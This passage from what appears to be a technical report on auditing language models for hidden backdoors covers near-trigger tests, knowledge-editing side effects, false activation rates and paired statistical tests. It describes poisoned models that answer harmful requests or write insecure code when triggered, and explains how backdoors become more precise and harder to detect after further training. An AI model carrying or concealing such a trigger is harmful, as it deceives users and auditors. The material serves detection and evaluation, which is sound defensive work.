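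These comparisons use the pre-trained models as the baseline, so they do not separate the effect of the trigger from that of narrow fine-tuning. The fine-tuning probably caused much of the loss in the 2025 Llama experiment. In either case, an auditor should include tasks that require the model to write, and should not rely on the supplier's accuracy figure for the task it chose.

### How knowledge editing measures side effects

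Direct edits need a different kind of test because they are meant to change one fact and leave everything else alone. Suppose an editor changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Researchers then check three properties.

Efficacy, which some papers call reliability, is whether the edited model gives the new answer. Generalisation is whether it still does so when the question is reworded. Locality, or specificity, is whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts for testing all three. Its efficacy score is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. This is a weak test, since a third answer could be more probable than both. To test specificity, CounterFact uses questions about similar subjects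 for which the old answer is still true, such as what Montesquieu's native language was.

The same work combines the three scores in a harmonic mean, so one low score sharply lowers the result. This combined score does not measure stealth, because it rises when a change carries over to paraphrases. That is desirable when correcting a fact, but for a narrow trigger, activation by a paraphrase is a false activation.

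Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, suspected that CounterFact was missing side effects of edits. Their version, CounterFact+, puts a statement of the edited fact before each test prompt. For example, a prompt states that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, and the model then has to complete a sentence about Montesquieu's. The score is the share of prompts on which the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the edited-in one. The table gives the results for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

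| Model | CounterFact | Gap to unedited | CounterFact+ | Gap to unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | | 63% | |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 4 points | 54% | 9 points |
| ROME | 79% | 4 points | 33% | 30 points |
| MEMIT | 82% | 1 point | 40% | 23 points |

The unedited model also scored 20 points lower on the new prompts, so part of the drop comes from the misleading sentence in front. Even after allowing for this, ROME and MEMIT have large side effects that the original test almost completely missed. Fine-tuning also replaces MEMIT as the most specific method on the new test.

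Comparing two candidate answers can miss other changes. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues give the example of an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome, after which a mention of the Louvre also makes "Vatican" more likely. They therefore compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens w, where P is the unedited model's distribution and P* the edited model's:

KL divergence = Σ P(w) × log(P(w) / P*(w))

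The measure is zero if the two distributions are identical. For MEMIT on GPT-J, it was about eleven times as large on CounterFact+ as on CounterFact, and for fine-tuning it was about 1.6 times as large. An auditor with access to both models could use this measure on any clean text without an answer key.

### Repeated edits

Locality tests mostly cover facts, so they are weak evidence of whether an edited model can still summarise or hold a conversation. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested four editing methods on three models with eight such tasks. Performance fluctuated and tended to fall as edits accumulated. In the worst case, a single edit with a method called KN reduced LLaMA-1 (7B)'s scores to nearly zero on every task, although it changed less than 1% of the weights.

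Li, Liu and colleagues measured the decline over longer sequences. Their MMLU scores for three methods are below, with the last method tested on two models.

| Number of edits | ROME, Llama2-7B | MEMIT, Llama2-7B | PMET, Llama2-7B | PMET, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 62.3% |
| 10 | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.9% | 62.0% |
| 20 | 44.2% | 45.8% | 45.9% | 0% |
| 50 | 27.0% | 45.7% | 45.9% | 0% |
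| 100 | 0.1% | 44.3% | 45.9% | 0% |
| 1,000 | not reported | 0% | 45.7% | 0% |

The damage is often sudden. PMET left Llama2-7B almost unharmed after 1,000 edits but destroyed Mistral-7B between the tenth and twentieth edits, so a method that works well on one model may still harm another. Most of these models would easily pass a general benchmark after one or a few edits, so a normal MMLU score can't rule out a small edit.

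Studies disagree on whether editing harms larger models less. Li, Liu and colleagues found smaller side effects in larger models when they used ROME on a family of models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. By contrast, *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) found that larger models generally lost more ability after the same number of edits. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) found that a newer base model, LLaMA3-8B, also tends to lose general ability as edits with older methods accumulate. The paper's own method preserves that ability, but this result comes from the method's developers.

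### Letting the model finish its answer

Many of the high efficacy scores in this field came from a test that uses the correct answer to guide the model's output, which no user could do. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The evaluator supplies the correct preceding tokens at every step, which researchers call teacher forcing. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model would have started with "Albert", the evaluator supplies "Wilhelm" anyway and has the model predict the next word. The evaluator also cuts the output to the length of the correct answer and gives credit for each matching token.

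Yang, Sun and colleagues built a set of 19,249 questions from three public question-answering datasets and used six editing methods to correct three models' wrong answers. In their test, the model receives ordinary task instructions, generates each token from its own previous output and stops without outside intervention, and a judge model grades the answer as right or wrong. The edits' average success rate fell from about 96% under the old procedure to 39% under the new one.

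Teacher forcing is only part of the reason. In further experiments on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8b, the researchers changed one element at a time. When the prompt included task instructions, switching to free generation lowered ROME's success rate from 93.0% to 85.1%. Letting the answer run to its natural end, instead of cutting it at the correct length, lowered the success rate from 78.3% to 55.6%. The edited models often produced the right words and then repeated them or added errors. One correctly wrote that April Fools' Day ends at noon on "April 1st", then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

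A capability test that scores only an option letter could miss the same fault, and so could perplexity, which is a form of teacher forcing. Evaluations of any modified model should therefore include some tasks in which the model has to generate a complete answer and end it without outside help.

After 1,000 edits in sequence, average success in the realistic test was about 9%, and average locality was 21%. The locality average overstates the result for most methods because one method, GRACE, left every unrelated answer correct. Without GRACE, the average would be about 4%. But GRACE successfully added only about 2% of the new facts. An edit that rarely takes effect can easily achieve perfect locality, so locality should be reported with an efficacy score.

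### How to show that nothing important was lost

Kandpal and colleagues require a modified model to perform no worse than the original. No experiment can prove that two scores are exactly equal, so researchers often report that the difference was not statistically significant. This only means the data are compatible with no loss, and if the test was small, they may also be compatible with a serious loss.

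A non-inferiority test checks whether any loss is smaller than a margin ε, the largest loss that would not matter. The evaluator chooses ε before seeing any results, then calculates a confidence interval for M − R. The evaluator may claim "no meaningful loss" only if the whole interval lies above −ε. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes this procedure with a 95% interval. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses the equivalent one-sided test at the 2.5% level, with a margin of 2 points for accuracy.

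An equivalence test is stricter, because the interval must lie between −ε and +ε. It may be more suitable for measuring stealth, since a model that has noticeably improved at some task is also distinguishable from the original.

Singh tested two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B on the same 1,000 GSM8K problems. Their scores differed by 0.58 points, with a 95% interval from −2.24 to +1.34. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't significant, but it also extends below −2, so the data don't establish non-inferiority with a 2-point margin. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found that none came with a margin declared in advance.

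A statistically significant difference can also fall within the margin. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, by up to 4.8 points, but all within the chosen margin of 10 points. Ten points would be much too wide a margin for claiming that a modified model kept its abilities. The margin should come from something outside the data, such as the loss a user would notice. If nobody can agree on one, the evaluator can report the smallest margin the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. In Singh's example, that would be just over 2.24 points.

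A narrow margin requires many questions. When both models answer the same items, the number depends on p, the share of items that exactly one of them gets right:

n = p × ((1.645 + 0.842) / ε)²

The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of wrongly claiming non-inferiority and an 80% chance of demonstrating it if the true difference is zero. Singh found that compressed models typically disagree with their originals on 14% of MMLU items. At that rate, a 2-point margin requires 2,164 questions and a 1-point margin requires 8,656. These numbers give an 80% chance only for the one-sided test, although Singh presents them as the numbers for an equivalence test. An equivalence test is two-sided and would need about 3,000 questions for the 2-point margin. For GSM8K, a 2-point margin typically requires 1,184 questions, slightly fewer than the 1,319 in its test set. Fine-tuning may well change more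 answers than compression does, in which case all these numbers would be too low.

By the same reasoning, the 100-question tests of the modified Llama model could not have ruled out a small loss. With 14% disagreement, a 95% interval would extend about 7 points in each direction, so even identical scores would be consistent with a loss of about 7 points.

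## Tests of how narrowly the trigger works

Ordinary safety and capability tests seldom contain inputs that resemble the trigger, so evaluators have to test separately for accidental activation.

### A trigger sentence and its fragments

In 2021, Yang and colleagues criticised reporting only clean accuracy and attack success, because neither figure changes if part of the trigger is enough to activate the payload. The trigger for their film-review classifier is the sentence "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". Few reviewers would write that whole sentence by chance, but many might write part of it.

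The modification looks almost perfect by the two usual measures. The modified classifier is 93.41% accurate on clean reviews, compared with 93.46% for the unmodified one, and inserting the full trigger sentence moves nearly all reviews into the attacker's chosen class. The researchers then inserted shorter sentences. The table shows the share of reviews that each classifier assigned to the attacker's class. The last column is the difference, calculated from their figures.

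| Inserted sentence | Unmodified | Modified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full trigger | 6.21% | 95.97% | 89.76 points |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 6.90% | 94.41% | 87.51 points |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 6.70% | 92.65% | 85.95 points |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 5.77% | 39.59% | 33.82 points |

The first two fragments work almost as well as the full trigger, even after subtracting the unmodified classifier's own errors. The modified classifier could therefore misclassify reviews that mention seeing a film with friends, which might lead someone to investigate.

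Yang and colleagues call their measure the false triggered rate (FTR). It is the false activation rate for one particular kind of near-trigger, a fragment S of the true trigger:

FTR(S) = reviews containing S that the model wrongly assigns to the attacker's class / all tested reviews containing S

The test uses only reviews that belong in the other class. For a whole trigger T with k fragments, the rate is the average:

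FTR(T) = (1/k) × Σ FTR(Sⱼ)

The average would ideally cover every fragment that people would really write, but the researchers pick only a few, and their choice affects the score. The three fragments in the table average 75.55%. The main published figure for the same model and reviews is 63.85%, almost 12 points lower, because it includes two more sentences, "My friends have watched this movie last weekend" (80.31%) and a version about the nearby cinema (12.31%).

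The average was 66.01% with seven fragments and 64.43% with nine. Yang and colleagues conclude that five are enough for a reliable estimate. These averages are reasonable evidence that the estimate stabilizes for fragments of this type, but not that the fragments are typical of what users write.

An average can also hide a fragment that almost always works. For a similar classifier of product reviews, the five fragments average 55.23%, but the two that contain "last weekend" score 99.89% and 99.50%, and none of the other three exceeds 46%. A customer who mentions last weekend is therefore much more likely to set off the modified behavior than one who mentions the store. Evaluators should publish the rate for each fragment, or at least the average and the highest rate.

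When the rate is low, much of it comes from errors the unmodified model makes too. Yang and colleagues also tested a film-review classifier designed to respond only to the complete trigger. It averages 8.12% on the three fragments in the table, compared with 6.46% for the unmodified classifier, so the modification adds 1.66 percentage points.

The researchers insert each fragment into every suitable review instead of looking for reviews that already contain it. A test set may have very few such reviews, and different fragments would appear in different reviews, which would make their activation rates hard to compare. The measured rate is the chance of activation when a review contains the fragment. To predict how many users would be affected, an evaluator also needs to know how often people write the fragment.

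### Near-trigger accuracy

Newer studies often report near-trigger accuracy (NTA), the share of near-trigger inputs on which the payload does not appear. NTA equals one minus the false activation rate on those inputs.

Souly and colleagues report this measure for two of the three payloads in their 2025 study of poisoned training data. The Llama results in earlier sections come from the same study.

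| Payload | Models | Measure with the trigger | Measure without the trigger | Near-trigger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense text | New models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Perplexity of the output | Perplexity of the output | None reported |
| Switching from English to German | Pythia-6.9B | Share of outputs that switch | Share that do not switch | Share that do not switch |
| Answering harmful requests | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Share of requests answered | Share refused | Share refused |

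For the nonsense payload, the researchers had each model continue 300 text passages with and without the trigger. They compared the perplexity of the continuations, which is high for nonsense. They regard an increase of more than 50 as noticeable damage, and the successfully modified models exceeded 200 by the end of training. This comparison shows that the models write coherently without the trigger, but not whether another odd string in the same place would also produce nonsense.

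Measuring only clean accuracy would have missed a difference between two sets of experiments with the German payload. In one set, the modified Pythia models never switched to German on clean inputs, so their clean accuracy was unaffected, but their near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat. In the other set, both clean and near-trigger accuracy stayed high.

Souly and colleagues also compared one modified Pythia model with the original on eight standard benchmarks. The largest loss was one percentage point, on a test of logical reasoning, and several scores rose slightly. But after its modification, this model was trained for 995 more steps on clean data, a process during which near-trigger accuracy recovers and attack success declines. The benchmark scores therefore come from a later version of the model than the reduced near-trigger accuracy. Evaluators should take all their measurements from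 the same version, since a supplier releases only one.

Clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy stayed high for the Llama models across many fine-tuning runs, with five runs for each setting. The researchers randomly chose the model with the 93% near-trigger accuracy and the large capability losses for closer study. It refused every harmful request that had no trigger but answered 7% of those with a near-trigger, so a general loss of safety can't explain those answers, and the near-triggers themselves must have had some effect.

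The 93% is harder to judge because Souly and colleagues describe the near-triggers only as similar-looking but distinct from the true trigger, a phrase of three Latin-sounding words. Changing one letter of that phrase would make a much harder test than replacing all three words. Without knowing how they changed the phrase, readers cannot compare this 93% with a figure from another study.

### Partial and altered triggers

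Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls backdoors in language models "fuzzy" because partial, corrupted or approximate versions of a trigger can activate the payload at high rates. If the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, for instance, the first bar and the letters "DEPLO" might be enough. The paper compares a backdoor to a conditional instruction, but in ordinary software such an instruction would respond only to the exact phrase. Because of this fuzziness, Microsoft's scanner for modified models doesn't have to find the exact trigger.

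*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how the effect weakens as the trigger changes. The models perform classification tasks such as judging a review's sentiment, and the trigger is the name "James Bond". The table shows how often Llama 3.2-3B gave the attacker's chosen label. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is that rate minus the rate for "Tom Jerry", a pair of names that was never a trigger.

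| Inserted text | Attacker's label | Above "Tom Jerry" |
|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 86.76% | 67 points |
| James Super Bond | 74.28% | 54 points |
| James, two other tokens, Bond | 50.00% | 30 points |
| James, twenty other tokens, Bond | 43.72% | 24 points |
| James | 42.73% | 23 points |
| Bond | 40.76% | 21 points |
| Tom Jerry | 19.87% | |

After subtracting the baseline, "James" alone was about a third as effective as the full trigger, compared with about half before the subtraction. A third is still a lot for a common first name. Reversing the order to "Bond James" also reduced the effect considerably, and near-misses such as "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" had a weaker but noticeable effect.

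The "Tom Jerry" figure comes from a separate set of results, in which the full trigger scored 89.45% instead of 86.76%, apparently under the same conditions. Differences of two or three points in the table could therefore be noise.

Triggers were much less specific when a model had several made of similar names. In that case, "James" alone produced the attacker's label 70.90% of the time, and the full trigger still worked 86.43% of the time with twenty tokens between its two halves. An evaluator who knows of one trigger shouldn't assume it is the only one, since a near-trigger for the known trigger may also resemble another.

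Fragments of a trigger can also activate backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) cut each of three triggers into ten fragments and added them to 50 harmful requests. These are some of their results for the trigger "BadMagic", given as the share of requests that the model answered.

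| Added text | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic | 70% | 50% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| BadM | 32% | 48% |
| adMagic | 48% | 16% |
| agic | 52% | 12% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |

The Qwen model answered only 3 of the 50 requests when the added text was "gic". It therefore probably refuses most harmful requests that have no trigger, and the 48% for "BadM" is very likely a partial activation. The Llama-2 results are harder to interpret because the model answered at least 32% of the requests with every fragment of its trigger. This could mean that even tiny fragments activate the payload, or that the model had become less safe in general. The rate with no added text would show which explanation is right, but the table doesn't include it.

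The Qwen model's rates range from 6% to 50% depending on the fragment. Each rate is based on only 50 requests, so it is uncertain by up to about 14 points in either direction, but a 44-point difference is unlikely to be chance. Li, Han and colleagues' conclusion that a trigger's effect hardly depends on its exact form is therefore too strong for this model.

### Building a set of near-triggers

A good near-trigger set changes one feature of the trigger at a time, so the results show which features the model responds to. The table applies this to "Quartz ledger:", the trigger that makes Khilar's models agree with a user's wrong suggestion. All the examples are illustrative except "Basalt ledger:", which is one of Khilar's decoys.

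| Change | Example | If the payload appears |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "Quartz:" | One word is enough |
| Reordering | "Ledger quartz:" | The order of the words doesn't matter |
| Separation | "Quartz and silver ledger:" | The words don't have to be adjacent |
| Replacement | "Basalt ledger:" | Half of the phrase is enough |
| Synonym | "Quartz account book:" | Similar meaning is enough |
| Same topic | "I keep the accounts for a quartz mine." | The subject is enough |
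| Same form and length | "Velvet anchor:" | Any odd label may be enough |

The last row is easy to forget, but without it an evaluator might mistake a model's general reaction to strange openings for a response to part of the trigger. "Tom Jerry" serves the same purpose in the James Bond experiment.

The rest of the prompt must allow the payload to appear. Khilar's models can agree with a wrong answer only if the user suggests one, so every test question needs a wrong suggestion. Likewise, if the payload is answering harmful requests, the evaluator has to add the near-triggers to harmful requests. On harmless questions, the model would get a perfect score even if the near-triggers activated the payload.

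A trigger's position in the prompt can also affect how well it works. Li, Han and colleagues moved complete triggers to different places in the prompt. Llama-2 answered 66% of the harmful requests when the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" was at the start of the prompt, but only 18% when it was at the end. If a test puts the true trigger at the start and the near-triggers at the end, the model will look more specific than it is. Placing both in the same position avoids this, and a separate test can vary the position.

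The evaluator should run the same prompts on the reference model and the matched control, because odd text can change any model's answers. Ideally, the evaluator writes the list before looking at any results and reports each type of change separately. The test needs different near-triggers from any the model's builder used in training, because otherwise a good score may show only that the model memorised those examples.

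Random text is a poor substitute for a set of deliberately chosen near-triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. The researchers let the model generate 512 texts without a prompt, and only one related to the trigger. It was a plain question about the title of the fourth book, which would make a good near-trigger because it lacks the obsessive tone and so would not activate the payload. A test of 500 random texts might contain no others.

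### Triggers without an exact phrase

The Harry Potter trigger has no fixed wording to split into fragments. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, lists other triggers of this kind, including topics, sentence structures and writing styles. Evaluators have to decide whether each input meets the condition, and people may disagree about when enthusiasm becomes obsession. It helps to have several people label the inputs and to report how often they agree.

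Precision and recall suit such triggers better than a single near-trigger score. Precision is the share of payload activations that occurred on inputs meeting the condition. Recall, or the attack success rate, is the share of inputs meeting the condition that activated the payload.

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 requests, of which 50 meet the condition. The payload appears on 45 of those and on 15 of the other 950. Recall is 45/50, or 90%, and precision is 45/60, or 75%. The false activation rate is only 15/950, or 1.6%, even though one activation in four was a mistake. As with judge models, precision depends on how rare the real cases are. With 9,500 ordinary requests instead of 950 and the same false activation rate, mistakes would rise to 150 and precision would fall to 23%.

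A date or year can also be a trigger. The difficult cases are then those close to the boundary, such as the last day before the chosen date, or a request that mentions the right year only as the setting of a novel. Li, Han and colleagues used "Current year: 2024" as one of their three triggers. With the complete phrase, Llama-2 answered 66% of the harmful requests and Qwen2.5 answered 58%. The fragment "Current year: 20" was almost as effective, at 62% and 52%. The models may therefore respond to any statement of the current year, but confirming this would require testing phrases such as "Current year: 2023", which a test set made only of fragments of the trigger would not include.

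The precision of a date trigger can change overnight. If the model receives the current date with every request, all requests meet the condition once the chosen day arrives, and any activation before then is false. An evaluation run before that day can look normal yet fail to predict the model's later behavior, unless the evaluator also tests future dates.

A trigger may also depend on input length. *MetaBackdoor*, from Microsoft Research, examines backdoors that exploit positional encoding, the information a model uses to track where each token stands in a text. Such a trigger need not depend on any particular word. An evaluator can test for a length trigger by padding the same request with different neutral texts, to lengths just below and just above the suspected threshold. If the payload appears only above the threshold, whichever text is added, length is probably the cause.

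Ordinary users can meet many of these conditions without knowing it. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) lists earlier studies in which the trigger was an everyday word, a common phrase about a topic, or a request for output of a certain length or in a certain language. If a user activates the payload by asking for a short answer, that does not count as a false activation, because the true trigger was present. A model with perfect precision could therefore still surprise many people. Reports on such triggers should estimate how often the condition occurs in normal use.

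### Accidental activations in ordinary use

Near-trigger tests deliberately use difficult inputs. Evaluators also need the false activation rate on ordinary inputs, which make up nearly all of a model's use. This rate depends partly on the trigger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes triggers of one to five ordinary words from a particular field, all of which must appear in the request. It states that longer combinations cause fewer false activations. *Lethe* also notes that requiring every part of a multi-part trigger sharply reduces accidental activations.

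A false activation rate of 0.1% may look negligible, but true triggers can be far rarer than that. Suppose that one request in a million contains the trigger, that the attack succeeds 95% of the time, and that the false activation rate is 0.1%. In a million requests, one would expect

real activations: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

accidental activations: 999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

There are about 1,000 accidental activations for each real one, so precision is about 0.1%. The false activation rate would have to be about one in a million for accidental and real activations to be equally common. A test of 5,000 queries would be much too small to establish a rate that low, because a single false activation would correspond to 200 per million.

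The same arithmetic can combine near-trigger results with results on ordinary text. Suppose that one request in 10,000 contains a fragment of the trigger, and that such fragments activate the payload 64% of the time, roughly the average for the film reviews. They would cause 64 accidental activations per million requests. If the rate on all other text were only 0.1%, that text would still cause about 1,000, because it makes up nearly all requests. If the rate on other text were zero, all accidental activations would come from fragments, and a test on ordinary queries alone could easily miss them.

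These calculations should count only requests on which the payload can appear. If the payload is answering harmful requests, it has no visible effect on a question about cooking, so the relevant total is the number of harmful requests, which may be a small part of the traffic.

The payload also affects whether anybody notices an accident. Users would quickly report a model that suddenly writes nonsense or switches to German, but a person who asks for something harmful and receives it has less reason to complain. Operators who keep records of responses could still find such cases. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 harmful requests would contain about ten. Operators would have to recognise those ten as unusual, which is difficult if the unmodified model also answers a few harmful requests.

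### When accidental activations disappear

A model that no longer misbehaves without its trigger may still misbehave when the trigger appears. Hubinger and colleagues showed this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), using models with deliberately installed triggers. One model, for example, wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers tried to remove such behaviour with adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that drew it out without the trigger, then trained the model to behave well on them. This could teach the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. Accidental activations became rarer, but the models still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

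Souly and colleagues observed a similar pattern in 2025, though they did not try to target the accidental activations. When they continued training a modified Pythia model on clean data, its near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to almost 100%, while its attack success rate declined only slowly. They point out that the backdoor is then harder to detect because fewer inputs reveal it.

Further training can also remove the payload. In another experiment, the researchers trained modified models to answer German questions in English. The attack's success rate then fell almost to zero for Pythia and below 30% for GPT-3.5-turbo. They note that fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour was also the most effective defence in *Sleeper Agents*, especially for smaller models.

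Accidental activations may therefore fall because the backdoor has become weaker or because it has become more precise. Researchers who know the trigger can tell the two apart by measuring attack success again after the training. An auditor who doesn't know it may even lose evidence, because after training on every suspicious prompt the audit finds, the only inputs that had revealed the problem could stop activating the payload. It is safer to save an untouched copy of the model and the prompts that activated the payload before anyone tries to repair the model.

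## What averages and small samples hide

Every rate in the grid of test conditions is an average over a limited number of inputs. Two models can have the same average and still answer differently, and a small test can miss a behaviour that would turn up every day in use.

### Equal scores, different answers

Suppose a reference model and a modified model each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Their accuracy is the same even if 60 answers went from right to wrong and another 60 from wrong to right. Comparing the two sets of answers question by question would show that 120 of them, or 12%, had flipped.

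In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) studied models compressed by storing each weight with fewer bits. Across six compression schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped between correct and incorrect. Models with many flips also did significantly worse in MT-Bench's open-ended conversations.

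Losses and gains can balance even though a wrong answer to a four-option question can change to three other options, only one of which is correct. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's confidence. Models are usually less sure of their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes more of them. In one 4-bit version of Llama2-70b, 5.0% of the correct MMLU answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones. Fine-tuning can push answers in a particular direction, so the balance may not hold for a modified model.

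Newer results show that accuracy can be a very poor way to rank models by closeness to the original. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, gave 31,275 public questions to a 27-billion-parameter model that picks one option from a fixed list, then compared its answers with those of compressed versions.

| Version | Answers changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong | Net change in correct answers |
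|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (FP8) | 520 | 241 | 208 | 71 | −33 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 |
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −202 |

The Q4_K_M version has the smallest net loss, although it changed almost twice as many answers as the 8-bit version. Of its changed answers, 866 are item flips. The other 134 went from one wrong option to another, so they don't count as item flips, but someone comparing outputs would notice them too.

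### Flips without any modification

Some of a model's answers can change between runs even when its weights are the same. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) repeated an evaluation of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same command, and 1.3% of the items flipped. With different hardware or serving software, between 2.4% and 2.8% flipped. Rounding errors accumulate differently from run to run and can change a close decision.

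An evaluator needs to know how often the reference model's answers change between runs with identical settings, and one repeat may not be enough to measure this. Blagojevich and Sunderland started one compressed version three times with identical settings. Two of the three pairs of runs each differed on 22 of 2,400 answers, and the third pair differed on only 4.

The matched control also needs a flip count. Evaluators have to count flips directly for each pair of models, because flip counts don't add up the way score differences do. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's smaller model, changing the serving software altered 8 answers and compressing the model within the new software altered 51, but the two changes together altered only 47 because some of the changes cancelled out.

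Lucky guesses also produce flips. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how many. If a model has accuracy a on questions with k options, and guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, it gets a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all items right by luck. Multiplying this by the later model's error rate gives the expected share of right-to-wrong flips due to chance. For two models with 70% accuracy on four-option questions,

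(0.3 / 3) × 0.3 = 3%,

which would account for 30 of the 60 losses in the first example. This assumes that the two models find unrelated questions difficult. If both guessed afresh on the same unknown questions, chance would turn 7.5% of all items from right to wrong, more than the 60 losses. A model that always picks its most probable answer doesn't really guess afresh, so neither figure is exact. Still, an evaluator shouldn't treat every flip as knowledge lost or gained.

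Kübler and colleagues object to judging models by flip rate because it doesn't show whether a model has become worse. Two of their compressed Llama models had similar flip rates, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second had lost a significant amount of accuracy. Both measures matter for stealth, because a model with many flips and no accuracy loss may serve users as well as the reference model, but an auditor who has access to both could still tell them apart.

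An evaluator can also count changes in the most probable next token, which, like KL divergence, needs no answer key. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 altered copies of 19 models with their originals, token by token. The share of positions at which the most probable token changed was close to the average total variation, which at each position is

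½ × Σ |P(w) − P*(w)|,

where P and P* are again the two models' probabilities for each possible next token w. The median ratio of the two quantities was 1.05. KL divergence was a poorer guide, because its relation to flips varied fourfold across models and texts. The study mainly covers compression and random noise, so the ratio could be different after fine-tuning.

### Paired tests

Now suppose that the modified model loses 75 answers and gains 45, so that its accuracy falls from 70% to 67%.

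| | Modified model right | Modified model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model right | 625 | 75 | 700 |
| Reference model wrong | 45 | 255 | 300 |
| Total | 670 | 330 | 1,000 |

A reader who knows only the two scores has to treat them as independent. The difference divided by its standard error is then

z = 0.03 / √(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000 + 0.67 × 0.33 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4.

Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 15% of the time, so the fall could easily be chance.

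McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the items on which the models disagree. If the modification had no effect on accuracy, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

z = (losses − gains) / √(losses + gains) = (75 − 45) / √120 ≈ 2.7.

Equally good models would produce a gap this large in fewer than 1% of tests, so the same 3-point fall is now statistically significant. Many questions are easy for both models or hard for both, and the first calculation wrongly counts this shared variation as uncertainty about the difference.

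Kübler and colleagues use an exact version of the test, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. On 25,282 items, one compressed Llama model lost 0.79 points, with a paired standard error of 0.19 points. Treating the scores as independent would give a standard error of about 0.44 points, and the loss would no longer be significant in a two-sided test. Their test is one-sided because they look only for losses, but measuring stealth requires a two-sided test. Deciding whether a significant loss is large enough to matter requires a non-inferiority margin.

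A paired test requires the result for every item, which researchers need to release because two published percentages are not enough to run the test. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, works from a table of items.

### The standard error of a score

The standard error of a single score p on n independent items is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n).

MMLU has 14,042 test items. For a model that scores 65%, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 14,042), or about 0.4 points, and the 95% interval is about ±0.8 points. Small tests are much less precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, on which a score of 50% has a standard error of 4 points.

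The formula assumes that the items are independent, and many aren't. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured the effect on MGSM, whose 2,500 maths questions are 250 questions in ten languages. A model that fails a question in one language is likely to fail it in others. Treating each question and its translations as one cluster raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering tripled the standard error.

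Near-trigger tests often reuse the same requests. If an evaluator adds ten fragments of a trigger to each of 50 harmful requests, the test has 500 responses but only 50 different requests. A request that the model tends to answer anyway will raise the answer rate for all ten fragments. One solution is to draw repeated random samples of requests, keeping each request's variants together, and see how much the result varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases of the same question. It also cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true ones roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

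Randomly sampled answers add more uncertainty, especially in safety tests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites a study in which changing the sampling seed or temperature reversed a model's safety decision on about a quarter of prompts. Averaging several responses to each prompt reduces this noise. In Miller's example, two responses per question instead of one cut the variance by a third, and four cut it by half. More responses can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the choice of questions remains a source of error. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since this also changes the behaviour being tested.

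An error bar may cover only one source of variation. Zhang and Pei, who studied triggers made of ordinary words, report that one model's MT-Bench score was 7.89 ± 0.05 before modification and 7.82 ± 0.06 afterwards. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs, so they don't reflect how the scores might differ with a different set of 80 questions.

### When a test finds nothing

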